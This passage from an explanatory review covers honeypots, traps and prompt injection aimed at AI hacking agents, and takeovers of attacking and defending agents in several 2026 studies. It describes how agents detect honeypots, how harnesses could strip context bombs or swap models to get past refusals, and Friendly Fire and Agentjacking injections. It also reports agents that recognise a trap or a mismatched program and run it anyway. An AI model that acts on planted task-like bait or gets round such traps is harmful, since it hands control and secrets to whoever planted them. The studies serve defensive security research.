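They conclude that "framing, not evidence" was holding the models back, because the telltale results appeared equally often in both versions. "Knowledge" would be a better word than "framing", since the longer prompt came close to listing the answers for three particular products, and an ordinary script could have checked the same list. The experiment is strong evidence that a public honeypot stops fooling agents once an attacker copies its fingerprints into a prompt. It did not test custom decoys, for which no such list exists.

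In the runs without fingerprints, Gemma recognised Cowrie in all 48 cases but never recognised the fake fuel gauge in 72. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that models do better on common services because these appear more often in their training data. If so, a custom decoy that few people have written about should keep working for longer. The experiment did not include larger commercial models, which may need less help to recognise decoys.

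Custom decoys can also have giveaways that their makers overlook. In the Gingerbread House experiment, Roh and colleagues hid words such as "honeypot" from the attacker. But the shadow copy ran in containers (isolated software packages) with different names from the real application's, and in seven runs an attacker that had gained control of a machine could see those names.

Even with a perfect list of fingerprints, Rouxii has to probe a honeypot before it can recognise it, and the honeypot records the probe. On the public internet this means little, since scanners probe everything all day. Inside a company's network, though, a single probe can raise an alarm, as it did in the Tularosa experiment. Fingerprints therefore stop an attacker from wasting time on a honeypot, but an internal honeypot can still reveal the attacker.

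An attacker that recognises a honeypot can also attack it. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws in the honeypot software and gave both versions of the agent ways to exploit them. The informed version chose to exploit them in 655 of 663 cases. It could disable one honeypot without being detected by its monitoring and falsify the data that another reported. The researchers told the maintainers before publishing, and Cowrie's maintainers have fixed the main flaw in their code. Until an owner installs such a fix, a honeypot that attackers recognise may be worse than none, because the owner might trust false reports.

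### Attackers on a budget

An attacker only needs to spend most of its money on machines that are probably real, even if it can't be sure which ones are fake. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a budgeting problem. The agent in the study faced 20 machines that all seemed to have a security flaw, of which 12 were genuine and 8 were honeypots. It had a budget of between $1 and $5, which had to cover everything its model read or wrote.

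Before each attack, a detector compares the machine's replies with those of known honeypots and real services, and gives the machine a score $b$ between 0 and 1 for how genuine it looks. The agent skips machines that score below 0.5. It ranks the others by

$$r = bV-(1-b)P,$$

where $V$ is the severity of the flaw, also between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a penalty for attacking a honeypot. Xie and colleagues set $P$ at 0.438, the average number of dollars that a simpler method had wasted on each honeypot.

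Suppose one machine has a nearly maximal flaw, with $V=0.98$, but looks only somewhat genuine, with $b=0.6$. Its score is

$$0.6\times 0.98-0.4\times 0.438\approx 0.41.$$

Another machine has a less serious flaw, with $V=0.75$, but looks very genuine, with $b=0.9$. Its score is

$$0.9\times 0.75-0.1\times 0.438\approx 0.63.$$

The agent attacks the machine with the less serious flaw. The other machine would need a score of about 0.75 for looking genuine to be as attractive a target. The formula is a rule of thumb, since it subtracts dollars from severity and $b$ is not a true probability, but it penalises bait that looks too good to be true.

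The agent follows two more rules once an attack has begun. It lowers a machine's rank as it spends money on attacking that machine, and lowers the rank by more if it is spending faster than planned. After breaking in, it checks again whether the machine is genuine and leaves if it isn't.

Xie and colleagues compared this method with choosing machines at random and with giving each machine an equal share of the budget. The table shows how many genuine machines the agent broke into and confirmed, averaged over three runs at each budget.

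| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The agent, which ran on OpenAI's old o3-mini, could break into only four of the twelve genuine machines, so 3.66 is close to the maximum of four. The samples are tiny. At $5, the full method confirmed 11 machines over its three runs, against 9 for equal shares and 7 for random choice.

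Xie and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Without the detector, the agent still confirmed 10 machines at $5, though it wasted $0.61 per run on honeypots instead of $0.18. Without the check after breaking in, it confirmed 8. Without the rule that lowers a machine's rank as costs rise, it confirmed one. Moving on from machines as their costs rose mattered much more than recognising honeypots. This makes tarpits and other traps that work by keeping an agent busy less effective, because an attacker can limit the damage with a spending rule without understanding the trap.

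The check after breaking in cut the money wasted on each honeypot the agent entered from $0.50 to about $0.04. That saving depends on an assumption Xie and colleagues built into the test, that honeypots block outgoing connections and genuine machines allow them. Honeypot owners often block these connections so that intruders can't use the honeypot to attack others. But careful companies block them on real servers too, and this attacker would abandon those servers as fakes.

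Defenders could exploit that mistake by making a real server look enough like a honeypot that it would score below 0.5 and the agent would leave it alone. Xie and colleagues did not test this. The fake security report in Tracebit's October test used the same idea, and some models believed it.

An attacker can also save money without avoiding detection. At $5, the agent still attacked 58% of the honeypots that had passed its first check. Losing four cents is trivial for the attacker, but if the honeypot is connected to an alarm, the attack has already alerted the defender.

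### Recognising a trap and falling for it anyway

Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai tested models with questions like those people answered in Honeyquest. Their white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*, covers 10,962 decisions by models from ten providers and compares them with people's answers. According to Horizon3.ai's summary, the models fell for deception more often than the people did. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) gives the people's rate as about 37%.

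More importantly, the models kept acting on traps they had identified as traps. Roh and colleagues call this the "recognition–action gap". If it is common, figures such as Rouxii's 97% overstate how well a prepared agent would protect itself.

Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of this, because choosing a trap there has no consequences for the model. But Roh and colleagues saw something similar in real attack runs. In ten of ARTEX's reports, the agent called at least one item a decoy or trap, and in five of those it still presented another planted secret as genuine. In one run, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password, which didn't work, and concluded that the password was a decoy. It then reported a secret key from the same file as a real discovery, whereas a person who had found one fake in a file would probably doubt the rest.

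ARTEX also had some warning, because its instructions told it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them. Claude Opus 4.8 had a longer version of this warning, which gave examples and asked it to note any decoys. It never reported a planted secret as genuine. The experiment cannot show whether the difference came from the model, the harness or the instructions.

One possible cause of the gap is that a decoy's contents usually stay in the prompt after the model has identified it as a decoy. If so, the gap may not last long, because a developer could have the harness delete a suspicious result or remove a suspected machine from the list of targets. Xie and colleagues' method already does something like this by skipping any machine that scores below a fixed threshold, even if its flaw looks promising.

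In Rouxii's results, the informed agent still recommended attacking 21% of the services it had labelled as honeypots. This may not show the same gap, because Rouxii offers sabotage as an option and the agent could have chosen to attack known honeypots deliberately.

Expecting deception also hinders the attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues asked the agent for its next action, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. The informed agent avoided 40% of the services it had planned to attack, compared with 23% for the uninformed agent. Some of those services were real, so the agent gave up useful targets along with the traps. An earlier test by Tracebit found that warning agents of possible deception made the worst outcomes significantly less likely. Defenders don't write the attacker's prompt, so Tracebit concludes that they can't use this effect, but they can announce the decoys,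 as the Tularosa researchers did, or leave a notice where an agent will read it.

### When attackers cannot check their results

Deception may last longer against an attacker that has no easy way to check whether it has succeeded. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) works out how much this could help against automated attempts to make an AI system break its rules, through prompt injection or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Part of the reasoning also applies to honeypots, which the paper does not study.

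The attacker's software writes many prompts and sends them to the target. Another model, the judge, scores the replies and picks out those that look successful. A person or a program then verifies a few of these, because verifying all would take too long.

Most defences refuse suspicious prompts. Refusals are easy to recognise, so the attacker's judge discards them and the attacker learns which prompts to change. Soosahabi and Namsani show that the attacker's chance of success can then approach certainty as the number of attempts grows. They propose replying with something harmless that looks like a successful attack. The judge selects these replies too, which makes the real successes hard to find.

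Let $\eta$ be the share of apparent successes that are real, and let $K$ be the number that the attacker can verify. However many prompts the attacker sends in one round, the chance of finding at least one real success is at most

$$1-(1-\eta)^K.$$

As an invented example, suppose the attacker can verify five replies. If 90% of the apparent successes are real, the limit on the attacker's chance of finding a real one is above 99.99%. If fake successes reduce that share to 1%, the limit falls to about 4.9%. Sending more prompts doesn't help, because the judge picks out more fakes too. Verifying more replies does help, and with 500 checks the limit is back above 99%.

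In simulations, misleading replies lowered this limit by a factor of up to 100. Soosahabi and Namsani also ran three existing attack programs against a vulnerable model behind a content filter. The misleading replies nearly eliminated real successes, and sometimes a program stopped early because it counted a misleading reply as a success.

The main restriction, which they state themselves, is that the analysis doesn't apply where the attacker can check every attempt directly and easily. Chismon's point that attackers get a clear signal of success implies that many steps of a break-in allow such checks.

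Stolen information is harder to check. A file of customer records may look right but be worthless, and the thief may not find out until somebody tries to use it. AgentSnare's agents claimed success hundreds of times based on invented files. This kind of deception should still work fairly well after a warning, because an attacker who knows that some files are fake still does not know which ones.

A defender can also make it risky for attackers to check whether a stolen key is real. The surest way to check is to use the key, but if it is a canary credential, a fake planted as a trap, using it raises the alarm. The attacker has to either leave the key untested or risk discovery. Better models may recognise more fakes by their appearance, but the attacker still faces this choice when a fake looks exactly like a real key.

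### Traps that rely on a refusal

Tracebit's July context bombs work only if the attacker's model or its provider has guardrails that the planted text can trigger. To test them, Tracebit built a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. The account held no decoys in the baseline runs and a single decoy secret containing the text in the others.

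The planted text nearly eliminated complete takeovers. It also cut the share of runs in which an agent gained administrator access from 57% to 5%, and the share in which an agent completed at least one of the ten routes from 91% to 15%. The effect was largest for the most capable attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, which gained administrator access in 93% of the baseline runs and in none with the planted text. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs with at least one completed route still fell from 80% to 22%.

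These are large effects for one short piece of text, but the text was hard to find. Most candidates that stopped a model in a short test failed when placed among tens of thousands of tokens of attack history. Tracebit also needed different text for different models.

This kind of trap could suddenly stop working even if the defender changes nothing. A provider might adjust its filters so that they no longer end a session over text in a file. Attackers might switch to models without guardrails, as Schneier on Security predicts, and Tracebit has not tested such models. Some attackers might only need to change providers. Tracebit's text for Chinese models worked on models it reached through Chinese providers, but where the provider's filter caused the refusal, the same model running elsewhere might continue the attack.

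An attacker could also keep the model and change the harness. Tracebit publishes its texts so that anyone can plant them, which also lets attackers write a filter to delete them. After a refusal, the harness could remove the last result from the history and continue, or pass the task to another model. These measures would take little work, but nobody has reported testing them against context bombs.

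The alarm would still work despite all of this, because the planted text sits inside a canary. In Tracebit's test, no agent completed a route without triggering a canary. If the agent doesn't refuse to continue, though, defenders may have little time to respond. In Tracebit's earlier test of ten models, the best attackers took a critical action after 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave defenders about an eight-minute head start.

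### Traps that ask the agent for something

Dario Pasquini helped design Mantis, which depended on prompt injection. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) described traps that contain no injection. Unlike Mantis, Shibboleth is meant to identify the model and harness behind an attack rather than stop it.

A Shibboleth trap is a fake service that offers something the agent wants, such as keys for installing software. Like many real services, it asks for information before handing over the keys. It may require the agent to state which model it runs on, and it refuses answers that are obviously outdated or made up. It may also ask for a short written explanation of why the agent needs the keys. If the agent names a believable model, the defender accepts the name. Otherwise, software compares the agent's writing with samples from known models.

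Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models with several harnesses and seven kinds of attack. They correctly identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two traps that collected both names and writing, mostly because agents gave their real names. They identified the model from the writing alone in 45% of runs on one trap and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

They also compared one of these traps with a standard prompt injection that asked the agent to reveal its model. The trap got the real name in 14 of 15 runs. The injection got it in none of 30. In every run that Pasquini and colleagues could assess, the agent recognised the injection during the attack, and in 12 of 21 it went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap because of it. No agent treated the trap's request for a model name as hostile while attacking. (They had to leave out 20 runs because the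 agents had read the name of the machine, which contained the word "trap".)

An attacker can defeat a request for the model's name with one instruction. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a particular false name whenever asked, the share of runs in which the models gave their correct name fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying them by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. These six models were easier to tell apart by their writing than the full set of 15, so accuracy may be lower for a wider range of attackers.

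The writing test would probably fail if the attacker used a different model to rewrite every message before sending it. Pasquini and colleagues did not try this. Rewriting would add some cost and delay, and the defender might identify the rewriting model instead.

They also identified the harness in 92% of runs on a separate trap, without asking the agent anything, by measuring such things as how long the harness waits for a slow reply before giving up. An attacker who knew about these measurements could change the harness's settings, and new versions of a harness might change them by accident.

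A defender who knew which model the attacker was using could make other traps last longer by choosing ones that suit it. Context bombs work best when the planted text suits the model, and the fake security report misled other models but helped GPT-6 Astra. However, Pasquini and colleagues analyse the recorded evidence after an attack, so nobody has yet shown that a defender can identify the model quickly enough to change the outcome.

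### What makes each trap fail

None of these studies measured lifetimes in weeks or months, but they do show how much an informed attacker would have to change.

| Trap | What it depends on | What would make it fail | What might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public honeypot | The attacker not knowing its fingerprints | A list of fingerprints in the prompt | An alarm on first contact inside a network |
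| Tarpit | The agent continuing to spend effort | A spending limit for each target | A delay up to that limit |
| Context bomb | A refusal by the model or its provider | A model without guardrails, or a harness that removes the text | An alarm when the agent reads it |
| Request for the model's name | An honest answer | An instruction to lie | Clues in writing style |
| Writing test | The agent's model writing its own text | Rewriting by another model (untested) | Clues about the harness |
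| Fake results | Checks being slow or expensive | A cheap, independent check | Doubt about the genuine results |
| Canary credential | The attacker having to use a key to test it | A way to tell fake keys from real ones | Reluctance to use any key |

An attacker would need only small, one-time changes to defeat the first four traps in the table. The maintainer of a popular attack tool could make these changes for all its users, perhaps within days of reading a paper. Attackers who don't update their tools would remain vulnerable, as the defenders' neglected honeypots do.

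Fake results and canary credentials should last longer because an attacker can know exactly how they work and still not know which items are fake. Suppose an intruder finds four keys and knows that one is a canary. If the keys look alike, the first one the intruder tries has a 25% chance of raising the alarm, however much the intruder has read about deception. The intruder can avoid the canary by using none of the keys, but then gains nothing from the real ones. Good encryption similarly stays secure when everyone knows the method and only the key is secret. The fake flaws that RedHerring adds to source code come closest to this standard because they rely on secret prime numbers.

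The advantage lasts only while the fakes are hard to tell from the real thing, and producing convincing fakes takes continual work. Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" and have automated its replacement. In their system, Claude Opus 5 designs a trap and criticises it for lack of realism. Five models then attack it three times each. Another agent uses the recorded evidence to try to tell the attackers apart. Afterwards, the system asks each attacker whether it suspected a honeypot and why. A third agent uses the answers to revise the trap, and the cycle repeats.

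If defenders can replace traps this way as fast as attackers learn to recognise them, the lifespan of any one trap matters less. But Pasquini and colleagues do not report what a new trap costs, and attackers can use a similar cycle to practise recognising traps, especially since the code is public. Many owners also won't keep up. An organisation that has not updated its honeypot for 31 months is unlikely to redesign it every few weeks unless a supplier does the work.

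## Can each side take over the other side's agents?

In a takeover, the other side runs its own code on the agent's machine or obtains the keys the agent holds, whereas most of the traps described so far waste an agent's time or reveal its presence. Mantis's counterstrike mode took over attacking agents in 2024. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also got agents to run untrusted code that could have given defenders access to the attacker's systems. In 2026, researchers took over newer attacking and defending agents.

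### Running code inside ARTEX

*ArtexPot* is a set of seven honeypots for use against ARTEX, the open-source attack tool from the Gingerbread House experiment. The security firm NebuSec released the honeypots in November 2026 after studying how material from a target reaches the container in which ARTEX version 0.3.15 runs.

*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes how the traps work. One exploits a flaw in a standard tool for copying exposed source code. Three hide code in files that agents routinely open, and opening the file runs the code. The other three offer working credentials, but the agent has to run a program that the target supplies to use them.

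NebuSec tested each of the first six honeypots three times with ARTEX running on DeepSeek and three times with it running on GPT-5.6. NebuSec's code ran inside ARTEX's container in 33 of the 36 runs, mostly in under three minutes. A run counted as a success only if ARTEX connected to NebuSec's server and NebuSec then completed four more tasks inside the container, using code it wrote after the connection opened. NebuSec used what it had learned to design the seventh honeypot, which worked in all 8 runs.

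None of these traps used prompt injection. NebuSec also tried direct prompt injection eight times and failed each time. Eight attempts are too few to show that ARTEX resists injection, since the result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 37%. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, reports using prompt injection to take over ARTEX running on GLM-5.3, although the agent had inspected an earlier version of the bait, suspected a trap and refused. Ransomfeed's *ARTEX Prompt Injection consente il dirottamento del worker di penetration testing* (December 2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 0.7.0 that lets a malicious website take over one of ARTEX's agents in a similar way.

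The two results conflict less than they seem to. Joensen's text looked like notes a careless developer had left for colleagues, and it offered the agent a way to get a key, so it was more like NebuSec's working credentials than a direct command. Heckel found the same difference in 2024. Once warned, GPT-4o rejected every direct command but still ran every fake exploit.

ArtexPot's result of 33 out of 36 is weaker evidence about language models than it appears. In four of the first six honeypots, which account for 24 of the runs, the agent used an ordinary tool or opened an ordinary file, and a human attacker who did the same would have run NebuSec's code too. These traps mainly exploit the software around the model. The traps with working credentials do test the model's judgement. According to NebuSec, the agent identified the risk and ran the program anyway because the reward was real.

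The rate is also specific to traps that NebuSec tailored to one version of one tool, running with its default settings. Modified copies of ARTEX are circulating, and some may behave differently. NebuSec has reported the flaw in the copying tool to its maintainer, and a fix would stop that honeypot from working against anyone who installs the update.

### Programs the agent cannot read

a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an American venture capital firm, tested a similar kind of bait in an offline lab. Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), an AI-written news report, summarises the results. The attacking agent had to pass several verification steps to reach its target, and one of them required it to run an unfamiliar program.

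At first, the agents ran the program in under 10% of trials. After the researcher obfuscated it, scrambling the code to make it hard to analyse, they ran it in nearly 100%. The roughly 100 trials used models including DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

The agents apparently rejected the program when they could see that it was dangerous, but ran it when they couldn't tell, rather than abandon the target. A sensible person would trust a program less if they couldn't tell what it did. a16z crypto attributes the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards models for completing tasks and so encourages shortcuts.

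Both models are small and cheap. That makes the result more relevant to current attackers, who often run ARTEX on DeepSeek's Flash models, according to a16z crypto. But it is weaker evidence of what a stronger model would do.

### Capturing the attacker's API key

A defender can also harm an attacker without running any code. A harness usually needs an API key, a kind of password that lets it use a model at the owner's expense. AgentTrap, the honeypot that did little to protect a database with a real flaw, also tells the attacking agent that it needs an API key to go further. The agent may then look for one on its own machine and send it to the honeypot.

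Wang and colleagues captured a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%), and all nine came from two of the eight agents.

| Attacking agent | Model | Keys captured | Reason for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, Claude Code, PentestGPT | Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 18 | The model refused |
| Strix | DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Pro | 0 of 6 | The agent's tools could not reach the key |
| pentest-ai, PentAGI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Pro | 0 of 12 | Not explained |
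| CAI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 of 3 | |
| CAI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 of 3 | |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 of 3 | |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 3 | |

Hardly any of these agents had a rate near the 18.8% average. With the Flash model, CAI and PentestAgent leaked their keys every time and never exploited the real flaw, while most of the others leaked nothing and exploited it.

CAI's instructions tell the model to check the target's replies for malicious content. CAI still failed, because the model treated the request for the key as a request for one more value to try in the attack. The Claude models recognised the same request as an attempt to steal credentials. None of the three agents that ran on Claude also ran on DeepSeek, so the harness could in principle explain some of the difference, but Wang and colleagues examined the records of the runs and attribute the difference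 to the models' reasoning.

Strix runs its attack tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and keeps the API key in a separate process outside the sandbox, so even a completely fooled model could not have leaked it.

### Friendly Fire

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, took over agents that were working for defenders. The institute's *Double Agents* (2026) introduced the attack, called Friendly Fire, on 8 July. In their test, a user asks a coding agent to test the security of the user's copy of an open-source library. An attacker has already added a few files to the library.

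In the attack that AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes, the library's documentation recommends a program as a routine security check. The agent reads this, inspects the program, judges it safe and runs it, and the program starts the attacker's code on the user's machine. The documentation never openly orders the agent to do anything, and running a security check is reasonable when the user has asked for security testing.

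The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models.

The attack works only if the agent is reviewing code that somebody else can alter and is able to run commands. Both agents were also in opt-in modes that let them run commands without asking the user, as long as an AI classifier considers the commands safe. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the tested setup had no sandbox between the command and the user's machine. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a blog post about Codex, argues that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack.

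Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate, so Friendly Fire's cannot be compared with ArtexPot's 33 out of 36. They also stopped once their code had run and did not try to gain further access.

In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. In others, Sonnet 5 noticed that the suspicious files were not part of the official library. Both models ran the program anyway. NebuSec describes the same behaviour in ARTEX, which is some of the best evidence that agents on the two sides share a weakness. An agent on either side may notice something wrong and still continue because the risky step seems to be part of its task.

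The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack and offered to help them reproduce it, though it fell outside both companies' programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither the *Exploit Brief* nor The Hacker News includes a reply from either company.

The AI Now Institute believes that no improvement to the models can fix the problem, because a language model cannot reliably separate untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises organisations not to use AI agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence. The demonstration shows that four models still had the problem in July 2026. The claim that no improvement can fix it rests on the same argument David C made about prompt injection, which concerns complete solutions. Many organisations would accept a model that was deceived once in ten thousand attempts, even though that would not be a complete solution.

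### How often prompt injection succeeds

Two tests from 2026, both on agents that do ordinary work for their users, found success rates of 0% and 85%.

The 0% comes from a contest described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the file. Some posed as administrators or claimed there was an emergency, and others wrote in several languages.

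If the emails had been 6,000 independent attempts, the true success rate would probably be below 0.06%. But they were not independent, since one person sent 20 variations within four minutes. By around the 500th email, the assistant had noted in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. When it read emails in batches, an obvious attack made it more suspicious of the emails that followed, so Irarrázaval changed the setup to make the assistant start afresh with each email.

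The contest was also hard to win because the assistant had explicit instructions never to reveal that file in response to an email. It was also told not to reply to emails, to save money, so contestants learned little from their failures. An attacker who can test messages on a private copy of the same assistant would have a better chance. Even at a rate of 0.06%, an attacker who sent the same message to 100,000 similar assistants would get about 60 leaks.

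At the other extreme, The Hacker News reports that the security company Tenet succeeded 85% of the time with an attack called Agentjacking. Tenet planted a fake bug report in Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor acted on it. The agents' different jobs probably explain much of the gap between 0% and 85%. An email assistant has no good reason to send secrets to a stranger, but a coding agent is supposed to act on bug reports.

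Other demonstrations do not include a success rate, but they show that a wide range of products is vulnerable. LMG Security (2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs hijacked five AI browsers, including Claude in Chrome, OpenAI's Atlas and Gemini, using only an email or a calendar invitation. The user did not have to click on anything. Two of the five vendors said there was nothing to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports a similar result against large companies' agents, achieved through a file that websites publish to guide language models.

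No two of these tests used the same attacks on successive models, so they cannot show how fast resistance is improving. But blunt orders do seem to work less often than they did. In Heckel's experiment in 2024, unwarned models obeyed a direct command in nine of nine trials. In 2026, the standard injection in the Shibboleth experiment failed in all 30 runs, and NebuSec's failed in all eight. Claude Code also detected and stopped an order to delete a project's code, which the project's own maintainer had planted to punish people who use coding agents. (Some other agents did not stop it.)

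Text that looks like part of an agent's task is still an effective way to fool it. Friendly Fire, Agentjacking and NebuSec's working credentials all give the agent an apparent reason to do what the other side wants. Training a model to ignore orders from strangers does little against this, because the model chooses the harmful action itself. Attackers and defenders are therefore moving towards the same kind of bait to fool each other's agents.

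### Isolation and secrets

Once an agent has been fooled, the damage depends on what it can reach. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a "lethal trifecta" of properties that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The Forum suggests that an agent doing risky work should never have all three.

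An attacking agent has to read what the target sends and send something back, but its operator can remove its access to private data. The agent needs a target, some tools and a model, but not the operator's database password or the results of earlier break-ins. Strix shows that it doesn't even need direct access to its own API key.

Many attackers have not taken this precaution. In the version of ARTEX that NebuSec tested, the control software, the agents and every command they ran shared one container with full administrator rights. The container also held the operator's API key, the database credentials and the key that signs logins to the control panel. Joensen found a similar arrangement and could have shut down the panel, copied its secrets or forged a login.

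Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines in early November with ARTEX control panels exposed to the public. Some of these may belong to researchers or legitimate testers, and an exposed panel is not necessarily easy to break into. But leaving a panel exposed is another sign of carelessness, and an operator who does so has probably not spent much time isolating the agents behind it.

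Anyone who maintains a copy of ARTEX could easily repair this weakness by running each task in a disposable container and storing the keys elsewhere. Everyone who installed the update would benefit. NebuSec's code might still run in 33 of 36 attempts, but the container it ran in would hold no keys.

Defenders can isolate their agents too. A company could have Claude Code review an unfamiliar library on a machine with no passwords and no internet connection, and Friendly Fire would then achieve very little. Milanov and Khlaaf object that sandboxes have flaws, citing two published ones in Claude Code's sandbox. This is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but a sandbox still helps because the attacker would need a second working exploit to escape it, and Friendly Fire did not include one.

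Many company agents are harder to protect because they need private data to do their jobs. An email assistant has to read the inbox, and an agent that investigates alarms has to see the company's logs. The company can't remove that data without making the agent useless, but it can restrict the other two properties, for example by letting the email assistant read only messages from known senders or write only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. So does asking a person to approve every action, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them carefully.

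Some newer designs try to avoid this trade-off. CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a small program before the agent acts, then tracks where each piece of data came from. Separate, ordinary software enforces rules about what the agent may do with data from each source, so text in an email cannot change the agent's instructions. This suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. It seems less suitable for an agent that investigates an intrusion or carries one out, because the agent has to decide what to do next from what it finds, and its opponent may have written some of that.

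### Why the losses are unequal

Suppose a careful attacker runs an agent in a disposable container on a rented server, with no secrets inside. If a defender takes over the agent, the attacker loses the work in progress and perhaps $20 in model fees, then starts another agent. If the defender's traps succeed as often as NebuSec's first six did, the attacker's expected loss is about $18 per attempt.

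Now suppose a company's assistant gives in to only 0.06% of malicious messages, the upper limit from Irarrázaval's contest, but a takeover costs the company $1 million (an invented figure). The expected loss is then

$$0.0006\times \$1{,}000{,}000=\$600$$

per message. The company's agent is about 1,500 times less likely to give in on any one occasion, and its owner still expects to lose over 30 times as much.

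The higher figure reflects the trust that a company places in its agent. Other systems accept the agent's commands because they come from an authorised account, so an intruder who controls the agent does not have to break into each system separately. An attacker whose agent is taken over can start a new one and carry on, but a company has to assume that the intruder copied everything its agent could read. It may have to change passwords, search other machines and tell its customers.

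An agent can also harm the company that runs it without leaving its sandbox. If it wrongly reports that a malicious library is safe, developers may add the library to their product. The AI Now Institute therefore says that agents should not read untrusted data if their output feeds an automated process or informs a security decision. An attacking agent can also return false results, but its owner usually loses only time.

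Careless attackers have much more to lose, because their containers might hold passwords from dozens of earlier victims and clues to the operator's identity. A takeover could then end a whole campaign or lead to an arrest. If losing such a container costs its operator $100,000, the expected loss in the same calculation rises from $18 to about $92,000 per attempt. Many people who run ARTEX with its default settings may currently be this careless.

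However, defenders cannot exploit an attacker's agent as freely as a criminal can exploit a company's, because the law in many countries restricts hacking back. NebuSec limited its public honeypot to gathering basic information and then disconnecting.

Defenders can reach the other side's agents more easily, because those agents come to the honeypot on their own. The attacker in Friendly Fire first has to alter a library that the victim will review. This is feasible, since criminals have tampered with popular open-source software before, but a honeypot's owner doesn't have to do that work. The defender's advantage is smaller when the attacker's target is an assistant that reads email from anyone.

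## What has been seen in real attacks?

Researchers have to find real attacking agents before they can learn whether decoys work on them. In a laboratory test, they know that an AI agent is attacking because they started it, but the owner of a real server sees only logins, commands and page requests, any of which could have come from a script, a person or an agent.

### A honeypot that looked for agents

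Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for attacks by AI agents using a modified version of Cowrie, a fake login service. They ran it for about three months at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave it domain names that suggested government defence work and listed it on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

The researchers used two tests to tell agents from scripts and people. They planted questions in the honeypot's replies, because a script that runs fixed commands can't answer an unexpected question. For example, a visitor who asked for details of the system also received a note about a secret command, with the name of the first US president as its key. Anyone who then entered the command with "Washington" had read and understood the note. The next message asked for a poem about the visitor's original purpose,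 in the hope that an agent would reveal its instructions.

A curious person could pass that test too, so the second test measured how quickly the visitor replied. Agents that Reworr and Volkov had built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read the note and type. Most scripts are just as fast, so speed alone would not identify an agent. Reworr and Volkov call a visitor a "potential" agent if it passes the first test and a "confirmed" one if it passes both.

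The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, and its operators attributed eight of them, about one in a million, to potential agents. Of the two they describe, one had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the planted instructions, though it never revealed its own instructions. The other often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person who happened to play along.

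The method misses any agent that reads the note and ignores it. Ignoring it may be common now, since agents resisted the standard injection that Pasquini and colleagues tried in 2026. But missed agents cannot explain such a low count, so agents were evidently rare among this honeypot's visitors. Even if only one agent in a hundred had answered (an invented figure), the eight that did would represent 800 agents, still only one in 10,000 attempts.

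AI agents may have been more common in attacks that the honeypot could not record. An agent that breaks into websites or cloud accounts has no reason to log in to a Cowrie honeypot, and an attacker who has chosen a valuable target won't spend time on a random machine. An agent can also write an ordinary script to carry out the attack, in which case the honeypot records only the script. Newer models that reason at length before each step might be slow enough to be mistaken for people.

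The count is also old. Reworr and Volkov published it in January 2025, 18 months before the release of ARTEX, and set up a public dashboard to continue it. The published count is a useful baseline for the period before attackers had convenient tools, but a poor guide to attacks in late 2026.

### Campaigns before ARTEX

Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the early cases, including LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukrainian targets. Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented it in June 2025. LAMEHUG requested attack commands from a language model while it ran, instead of carrying them all in its code.

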